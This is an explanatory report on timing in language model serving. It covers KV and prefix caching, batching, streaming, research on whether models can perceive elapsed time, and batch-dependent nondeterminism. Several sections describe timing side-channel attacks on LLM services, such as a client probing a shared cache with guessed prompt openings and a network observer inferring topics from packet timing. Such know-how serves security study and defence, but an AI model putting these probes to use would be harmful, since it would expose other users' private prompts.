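# Timing side channels in language model systems

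## How a reply is produced and where time enters

A language model service receives text from a customer (the prompt) and sends back text (the reply). Its machines serve many customers at once. The time they take on a request depends on the length of the prompt, on the reply, and on what else the machines are doing or have recently done. A timing side channel arises when a delay depends on something secret and an outsider can measure that delay. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) shows that an observer can work out the topic of encrypted conversations from the timing of network packets alone. Security researchers have known about timing side channels for decades, but older attacks often depended on differences of microseconds. A language model can take a fraction of a second to produce a single word, which makes the differences far easier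 to measure remotely.

### The life of a request

When someone types a question into a chat application, the application sends the server one prompt containing its own standing instructions, descriptions of any tools the model may use, the conversation so far and, at the end, the question. The model computes with numbers, so the server splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that each have a number in a fixed vocabulary.

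Next, a gateway assigns the request to one of the many copies of the model that a large service runs. In vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, the gateway scores each copy by adding four times the number of requests waiting there to the number running, and picks the copy with the lowest score (Gordic, *Inside vLLM*). Other gateways favor a copy that has recently processed a prompt with the same opening, since that copy can skip some of the work.

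The request then waits in a queue. The serving program works in steps, and at each step a scheduler picks which requests to process. Processing several requests in one step, called batching, lets them share a single reading of the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training. The processor must read through these weights to produce any output. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, puts the weights of Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, at 140 gigabytes, and the memory speed of an Nvidia H100 processor at 3.35 terabytes a second. Even with the weights split between two such processors, a single reading takes about 0.02 seconds, whether it serves one customer or fifty.

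Sharing has a price in time. Everything in a step starts together and finishes together, as Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, point out, so a small request that lands beside a large one takes as long as the large one. (The other requests in the batch can also alter the rounding in the arithmetic and, now and then, a word of the reply.)

A new request begins with prefill, the stage in which the model processes the whole prompt before writing its first token. The processor can work on the prompt's tokens in parallel because they are all available from the start, but a longer prompt still takes longer. vLLM can split a very long prompt into chunks and process them over several steps, so that it does not delay other requests. At the end of prefill, the model has assigned a probability to every token that might come next, and the server uses these probabilities to draw the first token of the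 reply.

The model then writes the rest of the reply in a stage called decode. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the model has to run repeatedly, usually producing one token per step. Most chat services stream the reply, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model generates it.

Streaming matters a good deal for this subject, because it turns one delay into a whole series of them. The client can measure the time to first token, which is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the reply, and after that every gap between one token and the next. For a reply of N tokens, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, decompose the wait like this:

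total time = time to first token + gap 2 + gap 3 + … + gap N

Sun and Xiao split the time to first token further into time at the gateway (including network transit), time in the queue, and the duration of the steps that process the prompt. Other customers' traffic mostly lengthens the queue. The prompt determines the processing time, unless the server has already processed its opening.

### The KV cache and prefix caching

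For every token, each layer of the model computes a key and a value, both lists of numbers. When the model works on a later token, it compares that token with the keys of all the earlier ones and blends their values, giving the closest matches the most weight. A token's key and value depend only on the text up to that point, so they don't change as the reply grows. The server stores them in the KV cache and reads them back at each step. Without this cache, the model would have to process the entire conversation again for every new token.

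By Singh's formula, the cache for Llama-3-70B takes 327,680 bytes per token, so a prompt of 8,000 tokens fills about 2.6 gigabytes. Servers cannot keep that much data for every user indefinitely, so they discard old entries to make room.

Prefix caching lets the server reuse stored keys and values across requests. If a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, the server can take the keys and values for the shared opening from the cache and run prefill only on the remainder. This is called a cache hit. If the server has to compute the opening again, it is a cache miss. The match must run unbroken from the first token because every key and value depends on all the text before it, so changing one word near the top makes the stored keys and values after it unusable. vLLM checks for a match in blocks of 16 tokens. It gives each block a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the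 block's tokens and the previous block's hash, so two prompts with the same tenth hash also agree on the nine blocks before it.

Hosted services add their own caching rules. According to OpenAI's documentation, a prefix must have at least 1,024 tokens to be cached on GPT-5.6 and later models, and it stays cached for at least 30 minutes, or at least 12 hours at a higher price. The cached keys and values are stored on individual machines, so a request benefits only if it reaches a machine that holds them.

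### A running example

The round numbers below are illustrative and don't describe any particular service. A prompt has 8,000 tokens, and the server prefills 20,000 tokens a second. The reply has 300 tokens, each of which takes 0.02 seconds to generate. On a cache hit, 7,600 of the prompt's tokens are already in the cache. The example excludes queue and network time.

| | Tokens to prefill | First token arrives after | Last token arrives after |
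|---|---|---|---|
| Cache miss | 8,000 | 0.40 s | 6.38 s |
| Cache hit | 400 | 0.02 s | 6.00 s |

With or without a cache hit, the reply ends 5.98 seconds after its first token, since 299 gaps between tokens remain. A hit makes the first token arrive in a twentieth of the time but shortens the whole exchange by only about six percent. An observer can therefore learn about the cache by timing the first token, and about the reply by timing what follows it.

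*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin et al., 2026) analyzed 6.12 billion requests that one commercial platform handled between April 2025 and April 2026. Total duration rose with output length and hardly depended on input length, while the time to first token grew mainly with input length. Cache hits reduced this time most for long prompts and made little difference for short ones. Most requests reused either almost all of their prompt or almost none of it, which makes hits and misses easier to tell apart by timing.

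The example's particular numbers are less typical. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the programming agents Claude Code and Codex. The cache supplied 95.7 percent of all input tokens, close to the example's 95 percent, and median writing speeds ranged from 34 to 61 tokens a second depending on the product and the measurement method, against 50 in the example. But the median model call read about 119,000 tokens from the cache, added 875 new ones and wrote 214. For Codex, the estimated time to first token was 3.1 seconds. A gap of 0.38 seconds is easy to detect on an idle server but much harder to detect within a three-second wait that varies from one call to the next. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) reports that how visible the difference is depends on model size, prefix length, load and hardware.

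### Two questions in one word

Zhu and colleagues found that most cache misses came just after a person had intervened. While the developer read the agent's result, thought and typed, the server often discarded the stored prefix. This report calls the elapsed time between a model's reply and the user's next message the user delay. In the running example, if the user goes to lunch before sending the next message, the first token takes 0.40 seconds to arrive instead of 0.02.

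A question about "timing" can mean either of two things. The first is whether the lunch break can change what the model writes. Clocks, caches and batches might make this possible, even though the server processes the same 8,000 tokens with or without the break. The second is whether somebody else can learn from the 0.38 seconds what the user asked or what the model answered. These questions are independent. Speed could leak the user's text even if the model always gave exactly the same reply to it, and releasing every token on a fixed schedule would not by itself prevent the words from changing on a busy day.

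### Side channels before language models

A side channel is an unintended signal, such as a delay, that depends on secret data and can be observed by someone else. The US standards agency NIST's glossary entry *Side-Channel Attack* applies the term to leakage from a physical cryptosystem, including timing, power consumption, and electromagnetic and acoustic emissions. Work on language models uses the term more loosely, applying it to any service whose running time reveals information.

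SSH, the protocol for logging in to remote computers over an encrypted connection, is a classic case. In an interactive session, SSH sent almost every keystroke immediately in its own packet, so an eavesdropper could see when the packets were sent but could not read them. *Timing Analysis of Keystrokes and Timing Attacks on SSH* (Song, Wagner and Tian, 2001) measured how quickly users typed 142 pairs of characters, with each pair repeated 30 to 40 times. Pairs typed with alternate hands, such as "v" then "o", took less than 150 milliseconds, while pairs typed with the same finger, such as "v" then "b", took substantially longer. The paper estimates that the timing leaks about one bit per pair of keystrokes, enough to halve the possibilities. A password character holds only four to eight bits, so this leak is significant. Using a statistical model of typing, the paper's attack program reduced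 the work of searching for random passwords of seven or eight characters by a factor of 50.

OpenSSH (2023), a free version of SSH, added a countermeasure 22 years later. It sends keystrokes at fixed intervals, 20 milliseconds by default, and then sends fake ones for a random period. OSV's *CVE-2024-39894*, an entry in a database of software flaws, records that a logic error in this feature sometimes left password entry open to timing attacks in versions 9.5 to 9.7.

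A timing side channel differs from a latency attack, which slows a service down to exhaust the machine or make it miss a deadline. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys latency attacks, including prompts that provoke tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning. An attacker using a side channel can leave the service running normally and measure its timing.

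### Who holds the clock

Two kinds of attacker recur in the research, and they see different things.

The probing client is a customer of the service who times their own requests. Yan and Zhang assume this attacker has one or more ordinary accounts, can send any prompt, and can record when each piece of each reply arrives. If the service lets the attacker share a cache with another user, the attacker can send a guess at the opening of that user's prompt and see whether the first token arrives unusually early. In the running example, this attack relies on the 0.38 seconds. The attacker cannot read anyone else's prompt or look inside the server.

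The network observer can see the size and timing of encrypted packets passing between a user and the service, but cannot read their contents. Carlini and Nasr note that an internet provider is in this position, as is anyone who has broken into a router along the way or who shares the user's wireless network. The observer doesn't need an account with the service during the attack, but having one beforehand helps, because the observer can use it to record what the traffic looks like for known prompts. The observer mostly uses traffic from the 5.98 seconds of streaming.

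An observer who guesses between two equally likely cases is right half the time, so success has to be measured against guessing. Carlini and Nasr set the problem up as a game. The user flips a coin and sends either a message with some property, such as asking for medical advice, or one without it, and the observer must use only the times to tell which was sent. The observer's advantage is how much better than guessing they do, on a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for certainty. In Sun and Xiao's notation, an advantage of ε means being right with probability (1 + ε)/2. Sun and Xiao measured advantages of up to 0.98 for detecting cache hits on unprotected test servers, or 99 correct answers in 100.

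With a prompt of a few hundred tokens, a cache hit saves only some hundredths of a second, and ordinary network variation can hide much of that difference. Suppose a probing client calls every wait below some cut-off a hit, and that 90 of 100 hits fall below it, but so do 20 of 100 misses. The client correctly classifies 90 percent of hits and 80 percent of misses, or 85 percent overall when the two are equally likely. Its advantage is 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.7, which is also the difference between the shares of hits and misses that fall below the cut-off, 0.9 − 0.2.

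The definition of advantage assumes that hits and misses are equally likely, which is rarely true in an attack. If only one guess in a hundred matches a cached prompt, then 10,000 guesses contain 100 hits, of which the client flags 90, and 9,900 misses, of which it flags 1,980. About 4 percent of the flagged guesses are real hits, although the advantage is still 0.7.

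## Why a model does not notice how long the user took

A text model cannot distinguish an hour's lunch break from a four-second pause if the conversation contains exactly the same words in both cases. Garikaparthi (2026) explains in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that the model receives tokens, and elapsed time is not among them. Many products also give the model access to a clock, however, and the length of the break can then affect its output.

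### The independence claim

Let X be everything the server feeds into the model, as tokens. Let Y be the reply and D the user delay. Hold the model's weights fixed, along with the sampling settings, which govern how the server draws each token from the model's probabilities. The claim is that anyone who already knows X learns nothing more about Y by also learning D:

I(D; Y | X) = 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information. It measures, in bits, how much knowing D would improve a prediction of Y made from X. It equals zero exactly when P(Y | X, D) = P(Y | X), meaning that, given X, the delay does not change the probability of any reply. Two users who wait equally long and send identical text may still get different replies, because the server draws tokens at random.

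The claim follows from how a transformer, the standard design for language models, computes. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token and combines it with information about the token's position in the text. Each layer then mixes these lists using the fixed weights, and the last one yields the probabilities from which the server draws the next token. For a reply of N tokens this gives

P(Y | X, D) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | X, y₁) × … × P(y_N | X, y₁, …, y_N−1)

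and D appears nowhere on the right, provided that the random draws don't depend on it either. The only ingredient that looks anything like time is position, and position counts tokens. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, make the same point about standard transformers. If the conversation so far has 8,000 tokens, the follow-up begins at number 8,001 whether it arrives after four seconds or four hours. Nor does anything count the seconds in between. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, describe a chat model as alternating between an active state and a standby state, and in standby no computation runs.

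The delay D and the reply Y are independent given the text X, but they may well be related across many users, because people who take longer may write longer or more careful messages, and the model's reply depends on the message. This relationship arises only through the text, so the reply can't hold more information about the delay than the text does: I(D; Y) ≤ I(D; X). The text is also a poor guide to the delay. Wang and colleagues contrast a user who thinks for a long time and types a few words with one who pastes a long passage in a moment. Ranking their delays by token count would put them in the wrong order.

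Getting from the formula to the everyday statement that a lunch break makes no difference takes three conditions:

- The input does not depend on the delay. If the application adds a timestamp, the formula can still hold, but the pause now changes X, and X changes the reply.
- Execution state does not alter the result. Other requests in the batch, or a cache that the server emptied during the break, could change the rounding in the arithmetic.
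- The service runs the same model with the same settings after the pause as before it. An operator who installs a new version over lunch changes the odds of every reply without touching X.

Product designers often break the condition on the input deliberately by including the current day, because an assistant without that information is not much use for planning a week.

### Guessing the time from the text

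A model without a clock can still estimate how much time has passed. It may have learned from training data how long people take to do things, and it can also use the amount of text so far. Researchers have mostly tested such estimates on the model's own working time, which should be easier to estimate because a given server generates tokens at a fairly steady rate, while people's pace varies.

Garikaparthi asked four models to predict how long 68 tasks would take them, then timed the tasks. The median estimate was 6.1 times the true duration for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 3.6 times for its GPT-4o. Two small open models had medians closer to the truth, but their estimates showed no significant correlation with the actual times. Asking afterward did not help much. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks it had just finished in 8 seconds, and 30 seconds for some agent tasks that had run for ten minutes.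 GPT-5 correctly picked the slower task in only 2 of 11 pairs where the harder-looking task was faster, which is worse than chance. It seems to have judged duration by apparent difficulty.

Wang and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion, that language models know to some extent that time passes. In the first of three experiments, they gave six open models 300 pairs of conversations and asked which reply took longer to generate. The prompt stated that the same model had produced both replies at constant speed. Accuracy ranged from 67 to 92 percent, and from 93 to 100 percent when the prompt included the token counts. The researchers then added false timestamps that showed the longer reply finishing sooner, but left the true token counts in place. The correct answer was now the one the timestamps indicated. The two smallest models chose it in 13 and 16 percent of cases and two larger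 ones in 40 and 49 percent, while two models trained to reason at length chose it in 94 and 99 percent.

In the second experiment, users added that they were in a hurry. Average reply length fell by 10.6 percent on easy science questions, 8.4 percent on school mathematics and 5.5 percent on graduate-level science, and accuracy barely fell on the two easier sets. The third experiment was a game called BombRush, in which the model had to find a bomb hidden on an eight-by-eight grid before it went off. Every token of reasoning used up simulated time, and each turn's prompt stated the seconds remaining. Some models wrote less as time ran down, one of them much less, while another was brief throughout and hardly changed.

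These results show that models can reason about time from a token count, a timestamp, a plea to hurry or a countdown, all of which are part of the input X. None of the experiments found a model responding to elapsed time that the input did not contain, and by the derivation above, none could have.

### How a clock gets into the prompt

The simplest way to give a model information about how long the user took is to write the time into the text. If one message is stamped 10:22 and the next 11:25, the model can calculate the delay by subtraction. An application can also offer the model a clock as a tool. The model then writes a request for the time, and the application adds the answer to the input.

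*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) notes that two programming agents, Codex and Claude Code, can already call tools that tell the time. Even an agent that never calls them gets clues, because logs carry timestamps and tools report how long they ran. The researchers asked three agents how long a task they had just finished had taken, and the agents relied on their transcripts to answer. With the session intact, the estimate from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by a factor of only 1.07. After the researchers removed the timestamps and other time cues, along with the model's encrypted reasoning, the factor rose to 5.4. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, it rose to about 2.6.

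In a chat application, the operator decides whether to tell the model the time. Garikaparthi lists the current timestamp among the things a model can receive through its system prompt. A date alone would show the model that the user came back the next day, but not that they took a break within the same day. Putting the time in the newest message instead of at the top of the prompt lets the system reuse the cached prefix.

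### TicToc: the right moment to look again

A model can use the elapsed time once it is in the input, but it may not. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset called TicToc, in which an assistant has looked something up with a tool, some time passes, and the user asks a question that the earlier result would answer. The assistant must decide whether to reply from that result or look again.

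The dataset covers 76 scenarios, of which 29 change slowly (such as an airline's baggage policy), 25 change now and then (hotel rooms) and 22 change within seconds or minutes (a stock exchange's order book). Some follow-ups repeat the earlier question, some compare two earlier results, and some retry a booking that failed. The researchers wrote example conversations by hand, had GPT-4o generate more, filtered these with GPT-4.1 and inspected the rest themselves, which left 1,864 conversations.

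Each conversation comes in three versions that differ only in the gap before the last question. The gaps average three seconds, three minutes and three hours in the fast-changing scenarios, and three minutes, three days and three months in the slow ones. There are 5,592 samples in total. At least five people rated each sample on a four-point scale from answering directly to making a new tool call. The researchers threw out surveys from annotators who repeatedly wanted a new lookup after a short gap but not after a long one. They also dropped every sample on which opinion was mixed, leaving 3,016. Annotators agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement).

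The score is the normalized alignment rate, which is the average of how often the model called the tool when people wanted it to and how often it refrained when they didn't want it to.

normalized alignment rate = ½ × (share of wanted calls made + share of unwanted calls avoided)

A model that always calls the tool gets ½ × (1 + 0), or 50 percent, and so does one that never calls it or flips a coin. An observer's advantage in telling cache hits from misses comes from the same kind of average, so a rate of 65 percent corresponds to an advantage of 2 × 0.65 − 1, or 0.3.

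Without timestamps, most of the 18 models scored close to 50 percent and the best slightly above 55. This is roughly what the independence claim predicts, because the three versions of a conversation are then the same input and a model has no basis for treating three seconds differently from three hours. It can beat guessing only to the extent that the topic hints at what people would want. With a timestamp on every message, OpenAI's models and some of the larger Qwen3 models (open models from Alibaba) improved noticeably, but none got past 65 percent, even though the researchers had removed nearly half the samples as too doubtful to score.

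Most models called tools more often once they had timestamps, even where people thought a call was pointless. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, even among conversations with similar time gaps, as if they were judging the information's age by the number of turns. Difficulty with subtraction explains little of this, since stating the gap outright ("2 minutes passed") added at most one to four percent for a few models and nothing for most. The written reasoning of six Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4 percent of cases.

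Reminding the models that the environment may change and that they should be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. A longer prompt with worked rules for when to look again helped o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models, considerably, but hardly helped most others. Further training worked much better. Cheng and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely than the rejected one. They required a wider separation between the two when the annotators agreed more strongly. All five models they trained improved greatly on scenarios absent from the training set. The largest had 8 billion parameters, which is evidence that small models can learn the skill. The 65 percent ceiling applies to models from 2025 and earlier.

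### Knowing the date and ignoring it

A newer experiment separates having access to the time from using it more cleanly than TicToc does. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a conversation in which the user had booked an appointment, such as a health check on May 6, along with notes on how to prepare. The user then returned and asked how to plan the evening. In the main condition, the prompt was byte-for-byte identical whatever the date, and only the output of an optional clock tool changed.

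Four of the five models showed their reasoning, and in the tests set after the appointment they called the clock in 105 of 112 cases. They could also do the arithmetic, answering 69 or 70 of 70 plain questions about dates correctly. Yet in 42 of 92 scored replies that followed a clock call, the model still treated the appointment as still to come. In one episode, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote that May 6 had passed and then told the user to copy down the May 6 details and try again tomorrow. The fifth model never called the clock after the date had passed. In 25 of its 26 scored replies, it prepared the user for an event that was over, as one would expect of a model whose input had not changed.

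Su and colleagues then pooled these results with two further conditions, one that wrote the date into the user's request and one that placed a finished clock call in the input. They compared what the reasoning stated with what the user got:

| Model | Replies scored | Reasoning stated that the date had passed | Reasoning stated it, but the reply treated the event as still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
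| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87 | 86 | 58 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 88 | 88 | 53 |
| hy3 | 87 | 84 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 84 | 84 | 0 |

All four models had the information and nearly always wrote it down, but two of them still gave obsolete advice more often than not. The successor to one of those two (last row) never did, which is a good reason not to call this a fixed limit of language models.

How the time was given made a large difference. Writing the current date into the request cut stale replies from 71 to 28 in 118 matched pairs. A note stating the current date, the date of the event and the fact that it had passed cut them from 73 to none in 123 pairs. The note may have introduced a different mistake, though: 54 percent of the replies in that condition contained wording associated with the appointment having taken place, which nothing in the record established. That count is crude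 and includes hedged phrases. With the clock reading already in the input, stale replies were more common after a longer absence, rising from 18 of 93 after thirty days to 30 of 93 after four months. Su and colleagues suggest that the model interprets words like "tonight" and "tomorrow" in the old notes relative to the new date, which is plausible but untested.

The tests used invented conversations in Chinese, and other language models did the scoring. Two judges from different model families agreed on 366 of 379 replies about whether the event was still to come, so the main finding is probably not an artifact of the scoring.

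### Deadlines

A model has to do more to meet a deadline than to notice that an appointment has passed, because the remaining time keeps shrinking while the model talks. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up the time it would take to speak at 150 words a minute. In one condition the agents learned only the total time, at the start. In the other they also saw the seconds remaining at every turn.

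With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a model that then powered ChatGPT, 12 of 300 negotiations (4 percent) ended in a deal when the agents knew only the total time limit, compared with 97 of 300 (32 percent) when they also got updates on the time remaining. The offers were about equally good in both conditions, but the odds that an agent would accept a given offer were more than six times as high with the updates. The same model reached a deal in 98 to 100 percent of negotiations when the limit was a number of turns, so it clearly could negotiate.

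It would be easy to read this as blindness to time in the strict sense of the independence claim, but the agents that saw no countdown were not wholly without information. They knew the speaking-rate rule and had the full transcript, which averaged 627 words, or about 250 seconds of simulated speech. A good part of the elapsed time was there to be worked out. In follow-up runs in May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues told the agents to do exactly that before each move. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal:

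| Model | Total time only | Told to track the time themselves | Remaining time at each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7 | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3 | 55.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3 | 14.3 | 35.3 |

The instruction worked better than the countdown for GPT-5.1-chat-latest but did not help GPT-5-mini. In the original runs with GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a vaguer cue also worked surprisingly well. Telling the model at every turn that the deadline was approaching produced more deals than giving it the exact number of seconds. The model seems to have lacked a reason to act on the time more than it lacked the time itself.

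Countdown updates also helped without the delay that simulated speech. With the time limits shortened to match, updates raised the share of deals at 30 seconds from 1 percent to 84 percent. The benefit varied by model, and only five of ten model configurations showed a statistically significant gain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic closed almost no deals in any condition, so its results are little evidence of how it handles time. The study also had no human comparison, so it is not known how well people would do without a watch.

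Current agents differ just as widely. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three of them to work on 222 tasks for set periods, from about a minute up to 60 hours, with a clock available throughout. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5 percent of the requested time in 63 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39 percent and Fable 5.1 in 4 percent. When asked to spend 16 times as long on the same task, Astra ran 12 times as long and Fable less than twice as long. Most of the gap remained when the researchers swapped the software, running Astra in Claude Code and Fable in Codex, so it comes mainly from the models, not the software that supplies the clock. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, however, the agent appeared to finish its work and then sat idle.

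### Elapsed time outside the text

All the clocks so far have worked through tokens, so that anyone holding the full prompt could see them. Siavoshian and colleagues built a system in which that is no longer true. They took a small open model with 3 billion parameters, froze its original weights and added a separate input for the number of seconds elapsed, τ. The system turns τ into 31 numbers: fifteen sines and fifteen cosines, with periods from about 13 seconds to 44 days, plus log(1 + τ). At many points inside the model it then adjusts the intermediate values h:

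h′ = h + α(γh + β)

Here γ and β depend on τ, and α scales the adjustment. Training starts with α at zero, so the adjustment has no effect at first.

In the accompanying benchmark, also called ChronoState, the prompt describes a situation, such as a background job that takes ten minutes, and the model picks one of four actions, such as waiting or fetching the result. The right choice depends on both the prompt and τ. The trained model was right 93 percent of the time with the true τ, 55 percent with τ set to zero, and 33 percent with the τ from another example. When the wrong τ called for a different action that was among the options, the model chose that action in roughly nine cases out of ten, which shows that it was using the hidden number to decide.

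The formula fails here if X means only the tokens. Two byte-identical prompts get systematically different replies because of τ, which appears in neither prompt, and I(D; Y | X) is greater than zero whenever τ reflects the user's delay. The formula holds only if X includes everything that enters the model, whether or not it is text.

The hidden channel has modest appeal as engineering. A model that Siavoshian and colleagues trained on ordinary written timestamps reached 99 percent. The hidden-channel version also scored only 51 percent on a type of problem (when a usage quota resets) that appeared in its training only in combination with others. Its advantage is that a user can't contradict or tamper with a number that isn't in the text. The untrained model's scores are the clearest evidence that having the time is different from using it. It scored 37 percent both with no time information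 and with the elapsed time written in the prompt.

### When silence is part of the input

When a speech system listens continuously, its input does reflect how long the user took. A text chat server receives nothing between turns, but a full-duplex system, which listens and talks at the same time, keeps taking in audio even when no one is speaking because it has to detect pauses and interruptions.

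*An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes such a system. It runs at a fixed rate of 12.5 frames a second, so each frame covers 80 milliseconds. At every frame, the language model reads the newest slice of the user's audio and produces either a piece of a word or a timing token, which can mark a pause or the start or end of a silence. The model has to keep running during silence, because otherwise the system would fall back into taking turns and the user could no longer interrupt it. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) describes Moshi, an earlier speech model with the same frame rate and three parallel streams, for the user's audio, the system's audio and the system's text. Padding tokens fill out the text stream so that all three stay aligned in time.

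In these systems, position does measure time. At 12.5 frames per second, a user who hesitates for ten seconds sends 125 frames of near-silence, so the number of frames gives the length of the pause. The equation I(D; Y | X) = 0 can still hold, but only because X now contains the delay.

Other designs mark silence with a dedicated token. *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026) uses one for intervals when the user is silent and waiting for a response. *DuplexCascade* (2026) links speech recognition, a text model and speech synthesis, and it inserts a marker meaning "no voice" into the text model's input whenever an interval passes without recognized words. If the user stays quiet after a reply, the model can output another marker, which means that the user is probably thinking and the system should do nothing for now.

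## How a pause or a busy server can still change the reply

A text model with no clock in its prompt can still answer differently after a long break. Other software may send the model different text after the break, and the server may be in a different state, which can change the order in which the model adds numbers.

### Software that trims the conversation

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history so that on later turns the model has a record of why it made each edit and tool call. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change, shipped on March 26, 2026, that removed older reasoning from any session idle for more than an hour. By then the conversation would have dropped out of the cache and would need to be processed again, so Anthropic shortened the prompt to make that cheaper and quicker.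 The software was supposed to trim the history once and then go back to sending the reasoning in full.

Because of a bug, the trimming repeated on every later turn. Once a session had passed the one-hour mark, each request made the server keep only the latest block of reasoning and discard everything before it. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn was lost. The model continued with less and less record of why it had acted as it did, and users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The removals also kept changing the prompt, which caused further cache misses and defeated the purpose of the change. Anthropic believes these misses explain separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast. It fixed the bug on April 10.

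The independence formula still holds in this case, because the pause affected the reply by changing the input X. But users couldn't see that change, since they had typed and read the same messages whether they came back after 59 minutes or 61. Even the version Anthropic intended would have made the reply depend on the pause, though only for one turn.

Trimming is one of several ways the software around a model can react to time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) sorts the sources of variation in agents by the layer at which they enter. When a tool is slow to answer, timeouts, retries and fallback paths can change the steps an agent takes. Databases, web pages and files can also change while the user is away, so the same tool call may return a different result. The model receives the effects of all these changes as text.

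A pause or a busy server could change which model replies. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, note that providers may put a new version behind an unchanged model name, and that OpenAI offers a "system fingerprint" field to help developers notice changes to its systems. Hydari and Iqbal also list routing among the hidden variables. If a service sent its overflow traffic to a smaller model, its replies would depend directly on how busy it was, but their list covers what could vary and is not evidence that any provider does this.

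### Why the order of addition matters

The remaining routes leave the text alone and change the arithmetic. Computers usually store fractions in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions:

(10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 0.1 = 0.1

10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 0.1) = 0

In the second line, the sum in brackets needs 21 digits, but a standard 64-bit number holds about 16, so the 0.1 is lost. Horace He gives a less extreme example in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025). He took four numbers ranging from a ten-billionth to 1, along with their negatives, and added all eight in 10,000 random orders. The true total is zero, but the computer produced 102 different totals, all of them tiny.

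A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every layer, and the server picks the order for speed. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORUN*, explain how other people's traffic affects that order. The shape of a batch depends on when requests arrive, how long their prompts are and how far each reply has got. Kernels, the routines that do the arithmetic on the processor, divide the work according to this shape.

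Suppose a kernel has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4 for one request. The exact total is 1,012, but the kernel keeps only three significant digits after each addition (real kernels keep more, but the effect is the same). If the request is alone in the batch, half the processor would otherwise sit idle, so the kernel splits the list between two units. One computes 1,000 + 4, which rounds to 1,000, and the other computes 4 + 4 = 8. Adding these results gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. If three other requests share the batch, there is enough work to keep the whole processor busy, so a single unit adds the whole list from left to right. The sum rounds back to 1,000 after each 4 is added, so the total is 1,000.

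Most such differences have no visible effect, because the most probable next token usually leads by a wide margin. They matter when the top two tokens are nearly tied. Joshi and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model completing "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", with a probability of 0.500 for "eggs" and 0.499 for "butter". If the server always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding, or temperature zero), a rounding difference that swaps the two probabilities changes the output from "eggs" to "butter". The model then generates the rest of the reply with "butter" as part of its input.

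Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured how such a difference spreads. They ran 350 requests through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model one at a time, then again at a load of six requests a second, and compared the 512-token replies. The first few hundred tokens were typically identical, and some replies matched to the end. In most replies, however, the first mismatch was followed almost immediately by another.

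### Batch invariance

The kernels that produce a language model's reply normally don't combine results in the order they finish, so a server that received the same requests in the same batches would give exactly the same answers. Before 2025, the usual explanation for varying replies was that a processor runs many calculations at once and combines them in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is mostly wrong for language models. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same data, gave exactly the same bits each time.

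The kernels lack batch invariance, the property that a request gets the same numerical result whatever else the server processes with it. The server's load determines the batch size, which determines the order in which the kernels add numbers. A customer controls only one request in the batch and cannot predict the load.

The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies had the same first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical, which is strong evidence that batching caused the differences.

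The rewrite fixes the order of addition for three operations: normalization, matrix multiplication and attention (the step that compares each token with the earlier ones). Attention is harder to handle because, when a reply has a long history, kernels split the stored keys and values among processor units, and the number of units available depends on the batch. The lab fixed the size of each piece instead of the number of pieces. A history of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232, however busy the machine is.

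### Warm and cold caches

A pause can affect the arithmetic even on a server with no other customers, because the cache may empty in the meantime. Algebraically, though, the server should get the same keys and values whether it reads them from the cache (a warm cache) or computes them again (a cold one).

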